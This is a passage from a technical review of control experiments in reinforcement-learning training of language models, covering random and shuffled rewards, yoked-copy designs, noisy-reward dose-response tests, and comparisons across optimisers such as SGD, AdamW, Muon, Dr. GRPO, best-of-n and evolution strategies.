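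The gains without clipping are better evidence because they show that clipping is not necessary, although it could still affect runs that use it. Shao and colleagues had also seen unclipped runs end at very different accuracies, so the difference between the two sets of results may partly be random variation between runs. The prompts also differed, which matters because this model is sensitive to its prompt.

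Clipping has a clearer effect on entropy than on accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' runs with coin-flip rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in either case. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't require the policy to become more concentrated on its most likely answers. Concentration isn't sufficient for a gain either, since in one run on harder problems the outputs became predictable without becoming accurate.

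*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests the two clipping limits separately and shows that the upper one lowers entropy while the lower one raises it. In three matched runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing the upper limit increased the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts but left average accuracy about the same. Clipping can evidently change how varied a model's answers are without changing how often they are right.

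### Leaked test questions

Wu and colleagues suspect that the gains involve memory more than reasoning. They found signs that the Qwen models' earlier training data included MATH-500 questions, so random rewards might help the models recall memorised solutions. To test this, they generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards produced steady improvement, but random and inverted rewards did not.

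Besides being new, the problems are bare calculations, whereas MATH-500 has competition-style questions in algebra, calculus and number theory. If coin-flip rewards work by triggering a habit tied to familiar-looking questions, they could fail to improve the model's bare arithmetic even if it had memorised no test answers.

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in benchmark questions, which a model reciting stored answers could not do. When they retold the questions with a different story, it stopped using code. The model may have memorised a way of handling a certain style of question, without necessarily memorising the answers.

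The vanishing gains on AIME 2025 are ambiguous for the same reason. Its questions were too new to have leaked, but they were hard and perhaps unlike the problems the model had trained on. With only 30 questions, a few lucky or unlucky answers also shift the score noticeably.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorisation inside the network and argues that certain layers, which it calls the Functional Anchor and the Structural Adapter, switch the model from reasoning to recall. For its tests, the paper treats a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. This assumes part of what the paper sets out to show, because a switch to code, a change in answer format or a real improvement in reasoning would also turn wrong answers into right ones, and the paper would count those questions as leaked. Questions chosen this way therefore cannot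 establish that the change in answers is due to recall, though the layers may well matter for that change. A stronger test would compare questions known to be in the training data with similar questions known to be absent.

Chen and colleagues conclude from two results that contamination does not account for the improvements. They saw gains with coin-flip rewards in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, but no comparable gain in the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated. The Qwen result suggests only the narrower conclusion that contamination is not sufficient for a gain. The Llama result can't show that contamination is unnecessary because, as they note, both the Llama model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500.

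Mao and colleagues provide better evidence on that point. They obtained large gains in some coin-flip runs on newly generated problems, though only from certain OLMo 2 checkpoints, so a gain does not require leaked test questions.

Even where questions did leak, contamination would explain only why the model can produce memorised solutions. Clipping, accumulated noise or something else would still have to explain why training makes those solutions more common. Clipping and contamination could therefore both be right about the same run, though they are often presented as rivals.

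### A low starting score

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that 49.4% understates what Qwen2.5-Math-7B could do before training, since another evaluation put the same model at 64.3% on MATH-500. The coin-flip run ended at 70.8%, so measuring from 64.3% reduces its gain from 21.4 points to 6.5.

Shao and colleagues' own tests show how easily the starting score moves. They evaluated the untrained model with five prompts:

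| Prompt | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Answers a program could read |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Prompt from an evaluation study called *Sober Reasoning* | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Prompt from the SimpleRL-Zoo project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| A paragraph of meaningless Latin filler text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The filler text alone raised the model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, a result that *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an online follow-up to their first post, also highlights. So 300 steps of training on coin-flip rewards raised the score only two points more than the filler text did without training.

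Formatting could explain part of the difference, since the checker gives no credit for answers it cannot read. It doesn't explain all of it, because the "Math Problem:" prompt produced fewer readable answers than the default and still scored higher.

When Shao and colleagues trained the model with each prompt, runs with the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts ended at similar accuracies despite starting at different ones. This is good evidence that the gain doesn't depend on one prompt, but it also means the gain was largest with the prompt that suited the model worst. Much of the 21.4-point gain may therefore come from abilities that a better prompt would have brought out without the training.

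Despite the baseline objection, the gain was not just a measurement error. The model did not change when it was trained with a constant reward and the same prompt, so the coin-flip updates must have caused the rise from 49.4% in that run, whatever the model could have scored with another prompt. The objection does, however, undermine the description of that rise as an improvement in mathematical reasoning.

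### Should stronger models gain more?

Chen and colleagues propose that coin flips help models that are already accurate. Take a group of $G$ rollouts, $n$ of them correct. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the rewards of the correct answers, each measured against the group's average, add up to

$$n\left(1-\frac{n}{G}\right)$$

This sum measures the push towards correct answers before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A coin flip usually gives a different sum, and Chen and colleagues call the shortfall "damage". They prove that its expected value is

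$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

They say that this damage decreases as $n$ grows, so a stronger model loses less and is more likely to improve.

The formula does not support that argument, because expected damage falls with accuracy only when more than half of the answers are already correct. With 16 rollouts, the expected damage is 3 when 4 are correct, 4 when 8 are correct and 3 again when 12 are correct. The damage should therefore be the same for a model that solves a quarter of its problems as for one that solves three quarters.

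A more serious difficulty is that $n(G-n)/G$ equals $n(1-n/G)$, so the expected damage equals the whole push that correct rewards would have given. The expected push that remains is therefore zero for every $n$, which leaves nothing to raise accuracy, even in strong models. Strong models have less damage because most of their answers were already correct, so there was less of a push to lose.

Another theorem in the paper divides the damage between two kinds of mistake, rewarding a wrong answer and failing to reward a correct one. For strong models, a smaller share comes from rewarding wrong answers and a larger share from failing to reward correct ones, but the total push is still zero.

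The variance of the damage is $n(G-n)/4G$, which falls from 1 when 8 of 16 answers are correct to 0.44 when 14 are. This fits Chen and colleagues' observation that training curves are smoother for accurate models. It might also help explain why runs that reached high accuracy under coin-flip rewards tended to stay there, as Shao and colleagues report, but it doesn't explain how they reached it. The variance is also symmetric between correct and incorrect answers, so runs at very low accuracy should be just as stable.

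Mao and colleagues raise a separate objection, based on an experiment in which two checkpoints trained on the same answers and the same random rewards improved by different amounts. Coin-flip rewards penalise as many correct answers as they reinforce, which *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* overlooks in suggesting that random rewards can reinforce correct answers when the model already gives them with high probability.

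Stronger models may still benefit more from random rewards, which is the pattern Chen and colleagues wanted to explain. In their experiments, the stronger distilled Llama model improved and the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. When they trained on difficult AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without much progress, while the distilled Llama and QwQ-32B improved early on. But these models differ in training history as well as accuracy, so the improvement might come from useful habits learned in earlier training rather than from strength itself.

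### Coin flips as a control

Coin-flip rewards carry no information about correctness, so when they improve a model, similar gains from other rewards on the same model are weak evidence that it learned anything from those rewards. For instance, training on a single problem with a correct label raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 26.0 points, while coin flips raised it by 21.4. When Shao and colleagues tested other model families with single-problem training and with a method based on majority votes, the gains often disappeared. In their ICML summary, they recommend using rewards that carry no information about correctness as a routine diagnostic, alongside tests on several model families.

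A run with coin-flip rewards is harder to interpret when the score stays flat. OLMo 2's score stayed flat, but the model may still have had useful habits that the coin flips failed to bring out in 300 steps. Two runs that move in opposite directions can also average to a flat line, as might have happened with the GRPO runs of Oertell and colleagues. An unchanged score under random rewards is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of contamination.

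When a model improves after training on coin-flip rewards, that result alone does not identify the cause. The program, checkpoint, prompt and test questions are the same throughout, so the run cannot show whether the gain came from clipping or accumulated noise, or whether it reflects a useful habit or a leaked question. Repeating the evaluation with a prompt that suits the starting model shows how much of the gain is adaptation to the prompt. Newly written questions in the same style as the old ones would test for leaks better than bare arithmetic.

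The coin-flip gain is also not a reliable measure of how much of the ground-truth gain is unrelated to correctness. Subtracting 21.4 from 29.1 gives the effect of the information in the reward, 7.7 points, only if the ground-truth run contains the same changes as the coin-flip run plus something extra. But by step 150, the number of problems answered in code had fallen by 88 under ground truth and risen by 85 under coin flips.

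## Shuffled, yoked and partly corrupted rewards

Assigning rewards by coin flip removes the information in them, but it also changes how many rollouts are rewarded and on which prompts. Shuffling and yoking avoid much of this because they keep the rewards from a real run and change only which rollouts receive them. Experimenters can also corrupt only some of the rewards and see how much of a trait remains. Psychologists used yoking long before machine learning researchers did and found a serious flaw in it.

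### Yoked animals and Church's objection

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) recounts a classic experiment in which Seligman and Maier gave pairs of dogs a series of electric shocks. One dog could end each shock by pressing a panel with its head. Its yoked partner received shocks of the same number and duration, but pressing its panel did nothing. A day later, each dog could escape further shocks by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had been able to end the shocks learned to do this as well as dogs that had never been shocked, while most of the yoked dogs did not learn it. The shocks alone could not explain the difference, because both dogs in a pair had received the same ones.

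Russell Church objected to yoked designs in 1964. The two animals are different individuals, and only one of them determines when the outcomes arrive, so the outcomes fit that animal's behaviour better than its partner's.

An invented example shows how this creates a bias. Suppose food makes half of all rats restless, so that they press a lever more often, and has no effect on the other half. No rat learns that pressing brings food. Restless rats in control press often and earn plenty of food, while unaffected ones earn little, so half of the rats in control press often. A yoked rat presses often only if both it and its partner are the restless type, which is true of a quarter of randomly matched pairs. Rats in control therefore press more on average, even though none has learned to, and testing more pairs would only measure this bias more precisely.

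Experimenters can make the animals in a pair more alike, though even littermates differ. *Slow Breathing Can Be Operantly Conditioned in the Rat* paired littermates, chose at random which rat in each pair would have control, and excluded pairs whose starting breathing rates differed by more than 20 breaths a minute.

Two copies of a language model are identical at the start of training. Schulz argues that this removes Church's bias, because only the treatment and random draws can make the copies differ, and the draws favour neither copy. The argument is strongest at the first update. After that, the copies have different weights, and the rewards still depend on the behaviour of only one of them. Schulz avoided this problem in a second experiment by writing both reward schedules before training began.

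### The same rewards, but different answers

Schulz tested whether control over rewards affects how quickly a model later learns something new. Copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small Alibaba model, played a text game in which they chose A or B twice. Supervised training had already taught the model to answer B and then A (BA).

The pairs then trained for 64 updates, each on eight games. The contingent copy, which had control over its rewards, earned a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 after BA and 0.1 after any other sequence. The yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order, regardless of its own answers. Either copy lost 0.2 whenever it chose B first, to represent the effort of pressing the panel. Each update also included some supervised practice of a second game, identical for every copy.

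Afterwards Schulz kept only the weights, clearing the prompt and resetting Adam's running averages. He also rescaled the weights without changing the outputs, since the scale of the weights can affect how fast a network trains. Each copy then learned a version of the game with new answer tokens, once for each of the four possible target sequences. Its score was its average performance over 32 updates minus its performance before the first update.

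The contingent copies gained 4.02 points more expected reward, after costs, than their yoked twins (95% interval 2.76 to 5.16). The contingent copy had the advantage in all eight pairs (exact test, p = .0078). Both groups performed about equally well after 16 updates, so control made learning faster but did not improve final performance. When the target was AA or BB, the contingent copies began slightly behind their twins but after four updates were about 10 and 12 points ahead, respectively, in the probability of giving the target sequence, so their advantage was not just a head start.

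Schulz found the same result when repeating the experiment from other starting checkpoints. The advantage was 3.02 points across eight newly trained checkpoints and 3.90 points across four checkpoints of the larger Qwen3-1.7B. But for the target AB, the advantage across the eight new checkpoints was only 0.61 points, with an interval that included zero. Every copy had already practised AB in the second game, which may have left little to learn.

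This comparison cannot show whether having control helped one copy or lacking it harmed the other. Schulz therefore added reference copies that practised the second game but learned nothing from rewards. The contingent copies gained 3.81 points more than the reference copies, and the yoked copies gained 0.56 points more, with an interval from −0.22 to 1.50. Control evidently helped, and there is little sign that lacking it did harm. Without the reference copies, the yoked copies' smaller gain could easily have looked like the helplessness seen in the dogs.

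The contingent copies answered BA in 4,039 of their 4,096 games, while the yoked copies did so in only 634. The yoked copies mostly answered AA, which avoided the cost. Because the cost depended on their own answers, they were not training on a pure null reward.

Even without a cost, giving two copies the same list of rewards would not have given them the same training data, because each copy trained on its own answers, which could be quite different.

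To see how much this mattered, Schulz used supervised learning to train more copies on the contingent copies' answers, without the game-by-game rewards. These copies gained 3.35 points over the reference copies, which is 88% of the contingent copies' gain of 3.81. Most of the benefit could therefore have come from practising one sequence about 500 times.

The link between answers and rewards caused this difference in what the model practises, so the difference is a confound only if the question is whether the link has any other effect.

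When a passive agent is trained on another agent's data, the data match, but the passive agent's choices never affect what it sees next. Schulz describes *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) as an earlier use of yoking. In it, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney trained a passive agent on the stream of data that an active agent produced. The two had the same architecture, loss, data and rewards, but only the active agent learned the task. The design follows a 1963 experiment in which one kitten moved itself through an environment while its partner was carried through it.

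### Fixing the answers in advance

In the second experiment, Schulz wrote all the training answers beforehand. Both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same answers in the same order, with no penalty for any answer. In every update, two of the eight games had the answer BA, and exactly two games earned a reward of 1. The contingent copy always received these rewards for the two BA games, while its twin received them for two games drawn regardless of their answers. The twin therefore trained on the contingent copy's rewards, shuffled within each group of eight games.

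The baseline for each game was the average reward of the other seven, so a rewarded game had an advantage of $1-\tfrac17\approx0.86$ and an unrewarded one $0-\tfrac27\approx-0.29$. In every update, each copy received two advantages of +0.86 and six of −0.29. For the contingent copy, the positive advantages always made BA more likely. For its twin, every game had a one-in-four chance of a reward, so the advantage of each game averaged zero, as in any within-group shuffle.

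For the later test, Schulz used supervised learning to teach the copies a new task with three answer options, three answers in a row, and a different prompt format and answer tokens. Over the first eight updates, the probability of a fully correct sequence rose 8.67 points more in the contingent copies than in their counterparts (95% interval 7.71 to 9.45), and the contingent copy gained more in all 16 pairs. The link between answers and rewards can thus affect later learning even when it cannot change what the model practises.

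The contingent copies also began the test 2.92 points ahead. The gain excludes this head start, but a model that starts higher may improve faster, and Schulz did not separate the two effects here.

For the first experiment, Schulz used a linear approximation of each copy, built from the copy's starting answers and its Jacobian, which describes how small changes in the weights change the answers. With each copy's own Jacobian, the approximation predicted advantages of 3.08 to 5.39 points across the four targets, close to the observed 3.27 to 5.39. When Schulz gave both copies the same Jacobian but kept their own starting answers, the predicted advantage almost vanished. The first experiment's rewards had therefore changed how the model responds to further training, which a test of its current answers would not reveal.

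The second experiment matches the answers, their order, the number of rewards and the sizes of the advantages, but not how far training moves the model in any one direction. The contingent copy's updates favour BA 64 times in a row, while its twin's largely cancel out. Schulz leaves open whether the benefit requires rewards that depend on the answers or only training that pushes consistently one way. The supervised copies in the first experiment suggest that consistent training is enough, since they gained nearly as much without any game-by-game rewards.

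Yoking has a similar problem in animal experiments. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* accepts yoking as a control for intermittent or delayed rewards, because the yoked animal experiences both. But behaviour also becomes more variable when a response stops earning rewards. Yoking can't control for this effect, because no particular response consistently goes unrewarded for the yoked animal. Likewise, a language model trained on yoked rewards might give more or less varied answers than its partner because no answer was consistently discouraged.

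The second experiment was also narrow. All 16 pairs came from one starting checkpoint, which already knew the rewarded sequence, and Schulz trained only part of the last four layers. Because the answers were written in advance, the training was not on-policy, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary reinforcement learning, where a model's answers change as it learns.

### Random labels

Shuffling has also been used in supervised learning. Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), trained image classifiers on random labels. The networks fit their training images almost perfectly, even though the labels contained nothing that could help them classify new images. High training accuracy therefore did not prove that a network had learned a general rule.

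Hewitt and Liang applied the same reasoning to probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal activations. Their control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. If a probe does nearly as well on this task as on the real one, its success on the real task may reflect its own ability to memorise words.

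Both methods depend on fixed labels, because a network can memorise a label only if it sees the same one repeatedly. A null reward has to keep changing, so a program that trains on a stored set of answers for several passes has to reshuffle the rewards before each pass. Otherwise the policy can learn to reproduce the answers that received high rewards by chance.

### Raising the noise by degrees

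Shuffling every reward only lets experimenters compare training with all of the reward's information to training with none of it. Corrupting progressively larger shares of the rewards gives a dose-response test. If the information in the reward causes a trait, the trait should develop more slowly as the noise increases and disappear when no information is left. If the optimiser would produce the trait under any reward, the trait should persist.

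Researchers usually describe the noise with two error rates. The false-positive rate $\rho_0$ is the chance that a wrong answer earns a 1, and the false-negative rate $\rho_1$ is the chance that a correct answer earns a 0. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that the average noisy reward $\tilde R$ for an answer whose true reward is $R^*$ is

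$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R\mid R^*]=\rho_0+(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,R^*$$

In the main experiments, $\rho_0$ was 0.1 and $\rho_1$ was 0.2. A correct answer earned 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so the gap between them shrank from 1 to 0.7. This gap, often called $J$, measures how much of the signal remains. At $J=0$ the reward is null, and below zero it favours wrong answers.

Because GRPO rescales the advantages within each group, noise in the reward replaces part of the useful signal with random updates without making the advantages smaller overall. As a rough guide, a policy needs $1/J$ times as many updates to receive the same total useful signal, or about 1.4 times as many at $J=0.7$. A trait that levels off early may therefore look the same at the end of clean and noisy runs even if the reward caused it, so it is more informative to measure how fast the trait appears.

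*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, includes several experiments with corrupted rewards. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for a share of the questions in mathematics training. Plesner and colleagues did this in programming tasks, for either whole groups of rollouts or single ones. Rad and colleagues compared the two kinds of error, also in programming.

| Experiment | Corruption | $J$ | Result |
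|---|---|---|---|
| Lv, Qwen2.5-7B | None | 1 | 75.85% on MATH-500 |
| Lv, Qwen2.5-7B | 40% of questions flipped | 0.2 | 72.02% |
| Lv, Qwen2.5-7B | 50% of questions flipped | 0 | No learning |
| Lv, Llama-3.1-8B | 30% of questions flipped | 0.4 | Collapse |
| Plesner | Up to 15% of groups flipped | 0.7 or more | Within 2 points of the clean run |
| Plesner | 10% of single rollouts flipped | 0.8 | 3.0 to 4.7 points lost |
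| Rad | Mostly false negatives | 0.3 | Score of 16.0, against 20.8 without noise |
| Rad | Mostly false positives | 0.3 | Score of 14.6 |

Qwen2.5-7B started at 4.82%, so at 40% noise, with a fifth of the signal left, it still made about 95% of the clean run's gain. At 50% noise it learned nothing, which shows that the reward mattered. A dose-response test should include the point at which all the information is gone, because an experimenter who stopped at 40% might conclude that the reward hardly mattered.

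The other rows show that $J$ is an incomplete measure of the dose. Plesner and colleagues' flips of individual rewards left more of the signal than flipping 15% of groups, but did more damage. Groups whose answers all earn the same reward may be part of the reason. If a whole group of wrong answers flips together, the rewards are still equal and GRPO makes no update. If each of eight wrong answers has a 10% chance of flipping, the rewards become mixed 57% of the time, and each mixed group produces an update in a random direction. More noise of this kind therefore adds random updates as well as removing information, and either could change a trait.

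Schulz proposes a test that could avoid this problem. It would randomly reassign rewards for a growing share of the prompts in a real training run, to see whether the model's later learning slows. If rewards are reassigned only within each prompt's group, unanimous groups stay unanimous, and at any point in training only the share of prompts with informative rewards changes.

The effect of noise also depends on the rest of the training setup. Gupta and Joshi report that, in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had no clipping, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

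### Errors that the policy can learn

In a dose-response test, the errors can depend on whether the answer is correct, but on nothing else about it. Otherwise the corruption adds a new reward for other features of the answer. In an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A false positive that occurred only half the time did not come to dominate the policy's answers in this way, because it gave the policy too little advantage.

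Cai and colleagues made their checker's error rate depend on format. It wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers in all of them. Correct answers still earned more reward on average than wrong ones in every format, but training lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%.

Experimenters also need to check how much of the reward they have actually corrupted. Zhu and Kang used wrong labels taken from a model's own mistakes, and the loss in accuracy rose steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 with 100%. But according to Gupta and Joshi, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels in one such set were correct, so an experimenter who had not checked would have overestimated the noise.

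### When noise causes the change

Some changes appear only when noise is added to the rewards. Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics and then tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. It scored 73.9% before training, 73.9% after training with clean rewards and 43.9% after training with noisy ones. Information about which answers were correct can't have caused the drop, because the clean rewards contained more of it and left the score unchanged. The noise is a more likely cause, perhaps together with the way the optimiser handled it.

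Cai and colleagues also tried to correct the rewards, by subtracting $\rho_0$ from each one and dividing by $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$. With this correction, the model scored 73.8% on ARC-Challenge. That looks like evidence that restoring the signal prevented the damage, but the correction changed the optimiser as well. GRPO's usual rescaling would have cancelled it, as they point out, so they stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation and by default used the average of the other rollouts as the baseline. For corrected rewards $\hat r_i$ and noisy rewards $\tilde r_i$ in a group of $G$, this gives

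$$\hat r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\hat r_j=\frac{1}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}\Big(\tilde r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\tilde r_j\Big)$$

The right-hand side is RLOO's advantage for the uncorrected rewards, multiplied by about 1.43. Adam largely removes a constant factor like this, so the correction does little more than replace GRPO's advantages with RLOO's. The 30-point difference must then come mainly from that replacement or from chance variation between runs. Cai and colleagues average their main results over five random seeds, but this could mean five training runs or only five rounds of test sampling. Several training runs with each method, on the same uncorrected rewards, would show whether the advantage formula caused the difference.

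## Changing the optimiser while the reward stays fixed

Researchers can also keep the real reward and replace the optimiser, which is the reverse of using shuffled or random rewards to remove the reward's information. If a model rewarded for correct answers becomes long-winded under GRPO, but not under another method that raises its score just as much, the reward alone can't explain the long-windedness.

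The smallest change to the optimiser replaces only the update rule, for instance Adam with SGD. A larger change replaces the policy-gradient algorithm, or a single part of it such as GRPO's division by length. The largest change uses no gradients, and either picks the best of several answers or searches for better weights by trial and error. These methods have few biases in common, so a trait that appears under all of them is unlikely to be an artefact of one. The trait could still come from the starting checkpoint, which is the same for all of them.

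### SGD, Adam and Muon

Adam extends SGD with momentum, which averages past gradients, and adaptive scaling, which rescales each weight's step. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared SGD with AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, and with two hybrids, one with only momentum and one with only adaptive scaling. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 35,000 mathematics problems. The scores below are averages over six mathematics and science tests, with answers of up to about 8,000 tokens.

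| Update rule | Momentum | Adaptive scaling | Qwen3-8B: score | Qwen3-8B: weights changed | Qwen3-1.7B: score | Qwen3-1.7B: weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Yes | Yes | 69.5 | 8.7% | 58.2 | 8.9% |
| SGD | No | No | 70.0 | 0.01% | 56.8 | 0.06% |
| SGD with momentum | Yes | No | 67.3 | 0.01% | 57.7 | 0.06% |
| RMSProp | No | Yes | 71.1 | 13.5% | 59.0 | 13.6% |

The Llama model scored 29.6 with SGD and 27.6 with AdamW. In programming, Qwen3-1.7B scored 8.7 points higher with SGD than with AdamW on the first attempt, but only 1.6 points higher when it had ten attempts at each problem. SGD and AdamW also performed about equally well under PPO.

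Accuracy barely depends on the update rule, but the share of weights that change depends heavily on adaptive scaling. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that rounding causes the difference in how many weights change. They trained in a 16-bit number format that discards very small changes, and adaptive scaling may make small updates large enough to be kept. In their abstract, they say that SGD changes fewer than 0.02% of the weights, which is true of Qwen3-8B, but elsewhere they give a range of 0.02% to 0.46%.

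These results are good evidence that the gains in accuracy don't depend on Adam, but weaker evidence that SGD is better. Two of the six tests are AIME papers with 30 questions each, so one extra correct answer on either raises the average by 0.56 points, more than SGD's lead on Qwen3-8B. The tables don't report variation between seeds. The paper reports trying five learning rates for SGD but only one for AdamW, so AdamW may have been at a disadvantage. Because the experiments measured only accuracy and weights, they don't show whether a habit such as verbosity would persist after the same change of optimiser.

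Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, compared AdamW with Muon and tuned both. Muon applies momentum and then reshapes the update to each weight matrix so that it is about equally large in every direction. Earlier work had suggested that a model pretrained with one of these optimisers performs worse when the next stage uses the other. To check this for reinforcement learning, they pretrained two 1.2-billion-parameter models, one with each optimiser, and then trained both with GRPO on mathematics. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 as a percentage, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

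| Starting model | Before GRPO | GRPO with AdamW | GRPO with Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2B, AdamW in pretraining | 4.2 | 7.6 ± 0.5 | 8.0 ± 1.1 |
| 1.2B, Muon in pretraining | 8.4 | 11.3 ± 0.8 | 11.3 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.2 | 77.8 ± 1.6 | 78.2 ± 0.6 |

The model pretrained with Muon was better before and after GRPO, but neither model did noticeably better when GRPO used the same optimiser as the model's pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, models that kept their pretraining optimiser forgot less of their pretraining data, but their final test scores were no higher.

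Zhao and colleagues also show that swapping optimisers without retuning the learning rate can mislead. When they continued pretraining every model at a learning rate of 0.00005, keeping the original optimiser appeared to work better than switching. The advantage disappeared once they tuned the learning rate for each combination. AdamW worked best at 0.00005 on the AdamW-pretrained model but at 0.0001 on the Muon-pretrained one, so the shared rate had put a mismatched pair at an unfair disadvantage. A shared rate would be even less fair for SGD and AdamW, for which Mukherjee and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.000001 respectively.

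### Removing the division by length

Oertell and colleagues compared whole policy-gradient algorithms using random rewards, but such algorithms differ in many settings, any of which could explain a difference in results. Changing a single term, such as GRPO's division by response length, is more informative.

If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens each have an advantage of −1, dividing by length makes each token's share of the advantage −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. This doesn't always make long answers more likely. If the policy chooses a length at the start of an answer, and long and short answers are correct equally often, the average advantage is zero at both lengths and stays zero after the division.

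The bias appears when the policy can still change the length after the outcome is largely settled. Suppose that after a mistake it carries on to 1,000 tokens with probability $q$ and otherwise stops at 100, and that both answers end up wrong. The average push on the log-odds of carrying on is

$$q(1-q)\,(0.01-0.001)$$

which is 0.00225 when $q$ is one half. The policy therefore learns to keep writing after a mistake. Without the division, both choices get the same penalty and the push is zero. After a correct derivation the signs reverse, and the policy learns to stop sooner.

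GRPO's positive and negative advantages balance, so these two pushes have the same total strength. Which one dominates depends on how many answers each affects. If the policy can adjust the two cases separately, the first change in average length at accuracy $p$ is proportional to

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(1-2p)$$

The change from longer to shorter answers therefore comes at an accuracy of 50%.

A coin-flip reward would not reveal any of this, because it gives answers of any length an average advantage of zero, which removes the systematic push. Tokens in the 100-token answer get +0.01 as often as −0.01, and tokens in the 1,000-token answer get +0.001 as often as −0.001. Length could still drift through second-order effects, because the noise is ten times stronger in the short answer.

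The right test keeps the real reward and removes the division by length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* did this with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. Answers grew under both algorithms while the reward was rising, but under GRPO they kept growing after the improvement had slowed. Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers at similar accuracy. The division therefore explains only part of the growth. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, so the difference cannot be attributed to the division by length alone. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept the division by the standard deviation and changed only the weighting of tokens, giving each token in a group equal weight. This also restrained the growth in length, which makes the division by length the likelier cause.

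### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. It doesn't change the weights, so Adam, clipping and the division by length can't affect the result. If the rewards are random, the chosen answer is an ordinary sample from the policy, so there is no drift.

This makes best-of-n a good way to measure what the reward itself selects. Return to the invented model whose answers average 400 tokens before training and 900 after. Suppose it solves each problem a quarter of the time, with correct answers averaging 550 tokens and wrong ones 350. With four attempts, it has a 68% chance of producing at least one correct answer, so the chosen answers average about

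$$0.68\times550+0.32\times350\approx487$$

tokens. However large $n$ becomes, the average cannot exceed 550. Selecting correct answers from the starting policy therefore explains at most 150 of the 500 extra tokens.

The other 350 could arise without any bias in the optimiser. In reinforcement learning, each round starts from the policy that the last one produced, so repeated selection by the reward can gradually lead to answers that the starting policy would almost never write. Best-of-n covers only the first stage of this process. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers and repeating the procedure would extend the test to later stages, but it would also bring back an update rule with its own biases.

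### Searching without gradients

Evolution strategies do train the model, but without computing a gradient. In the version that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied to language models, each iteration makes 30 copies of the model and adds different random noise to the weights of each. The program scores every copy with the reward function and converts the scores to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations each one lies from the average. It then updates the original weights $\theta$ by

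$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

where $N$ is the number of copies, $\varepsilon_n$ the noise in copy $n$, $z_n$ its z-score and $\alpha$ the step size. Noise that raised the reward pulls the weights towards it, and noise that lowered the reward pushes them away. Because each copy gets a single score, the method has no token-level advantages, clipping or division by length.

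Qiu and colleagues tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target number using given numbers and basic arithmetic. It beat PPO and GRPO on all seven models. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two small models, with different results:

| Accuracy on Countdown | Evolution strategies, Qiu and colleagues | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | Evolution strategies, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
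|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The two GRPO scores for the Qwen model differ by almost 42 points, and those for the Llama model by 23. Both gaps are larger than any difference between the two methods within either paper for these models. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the implementation of GRPO, the tuning or the evaluation might explain the gaps. Any of these could make one optimiser look better than another.

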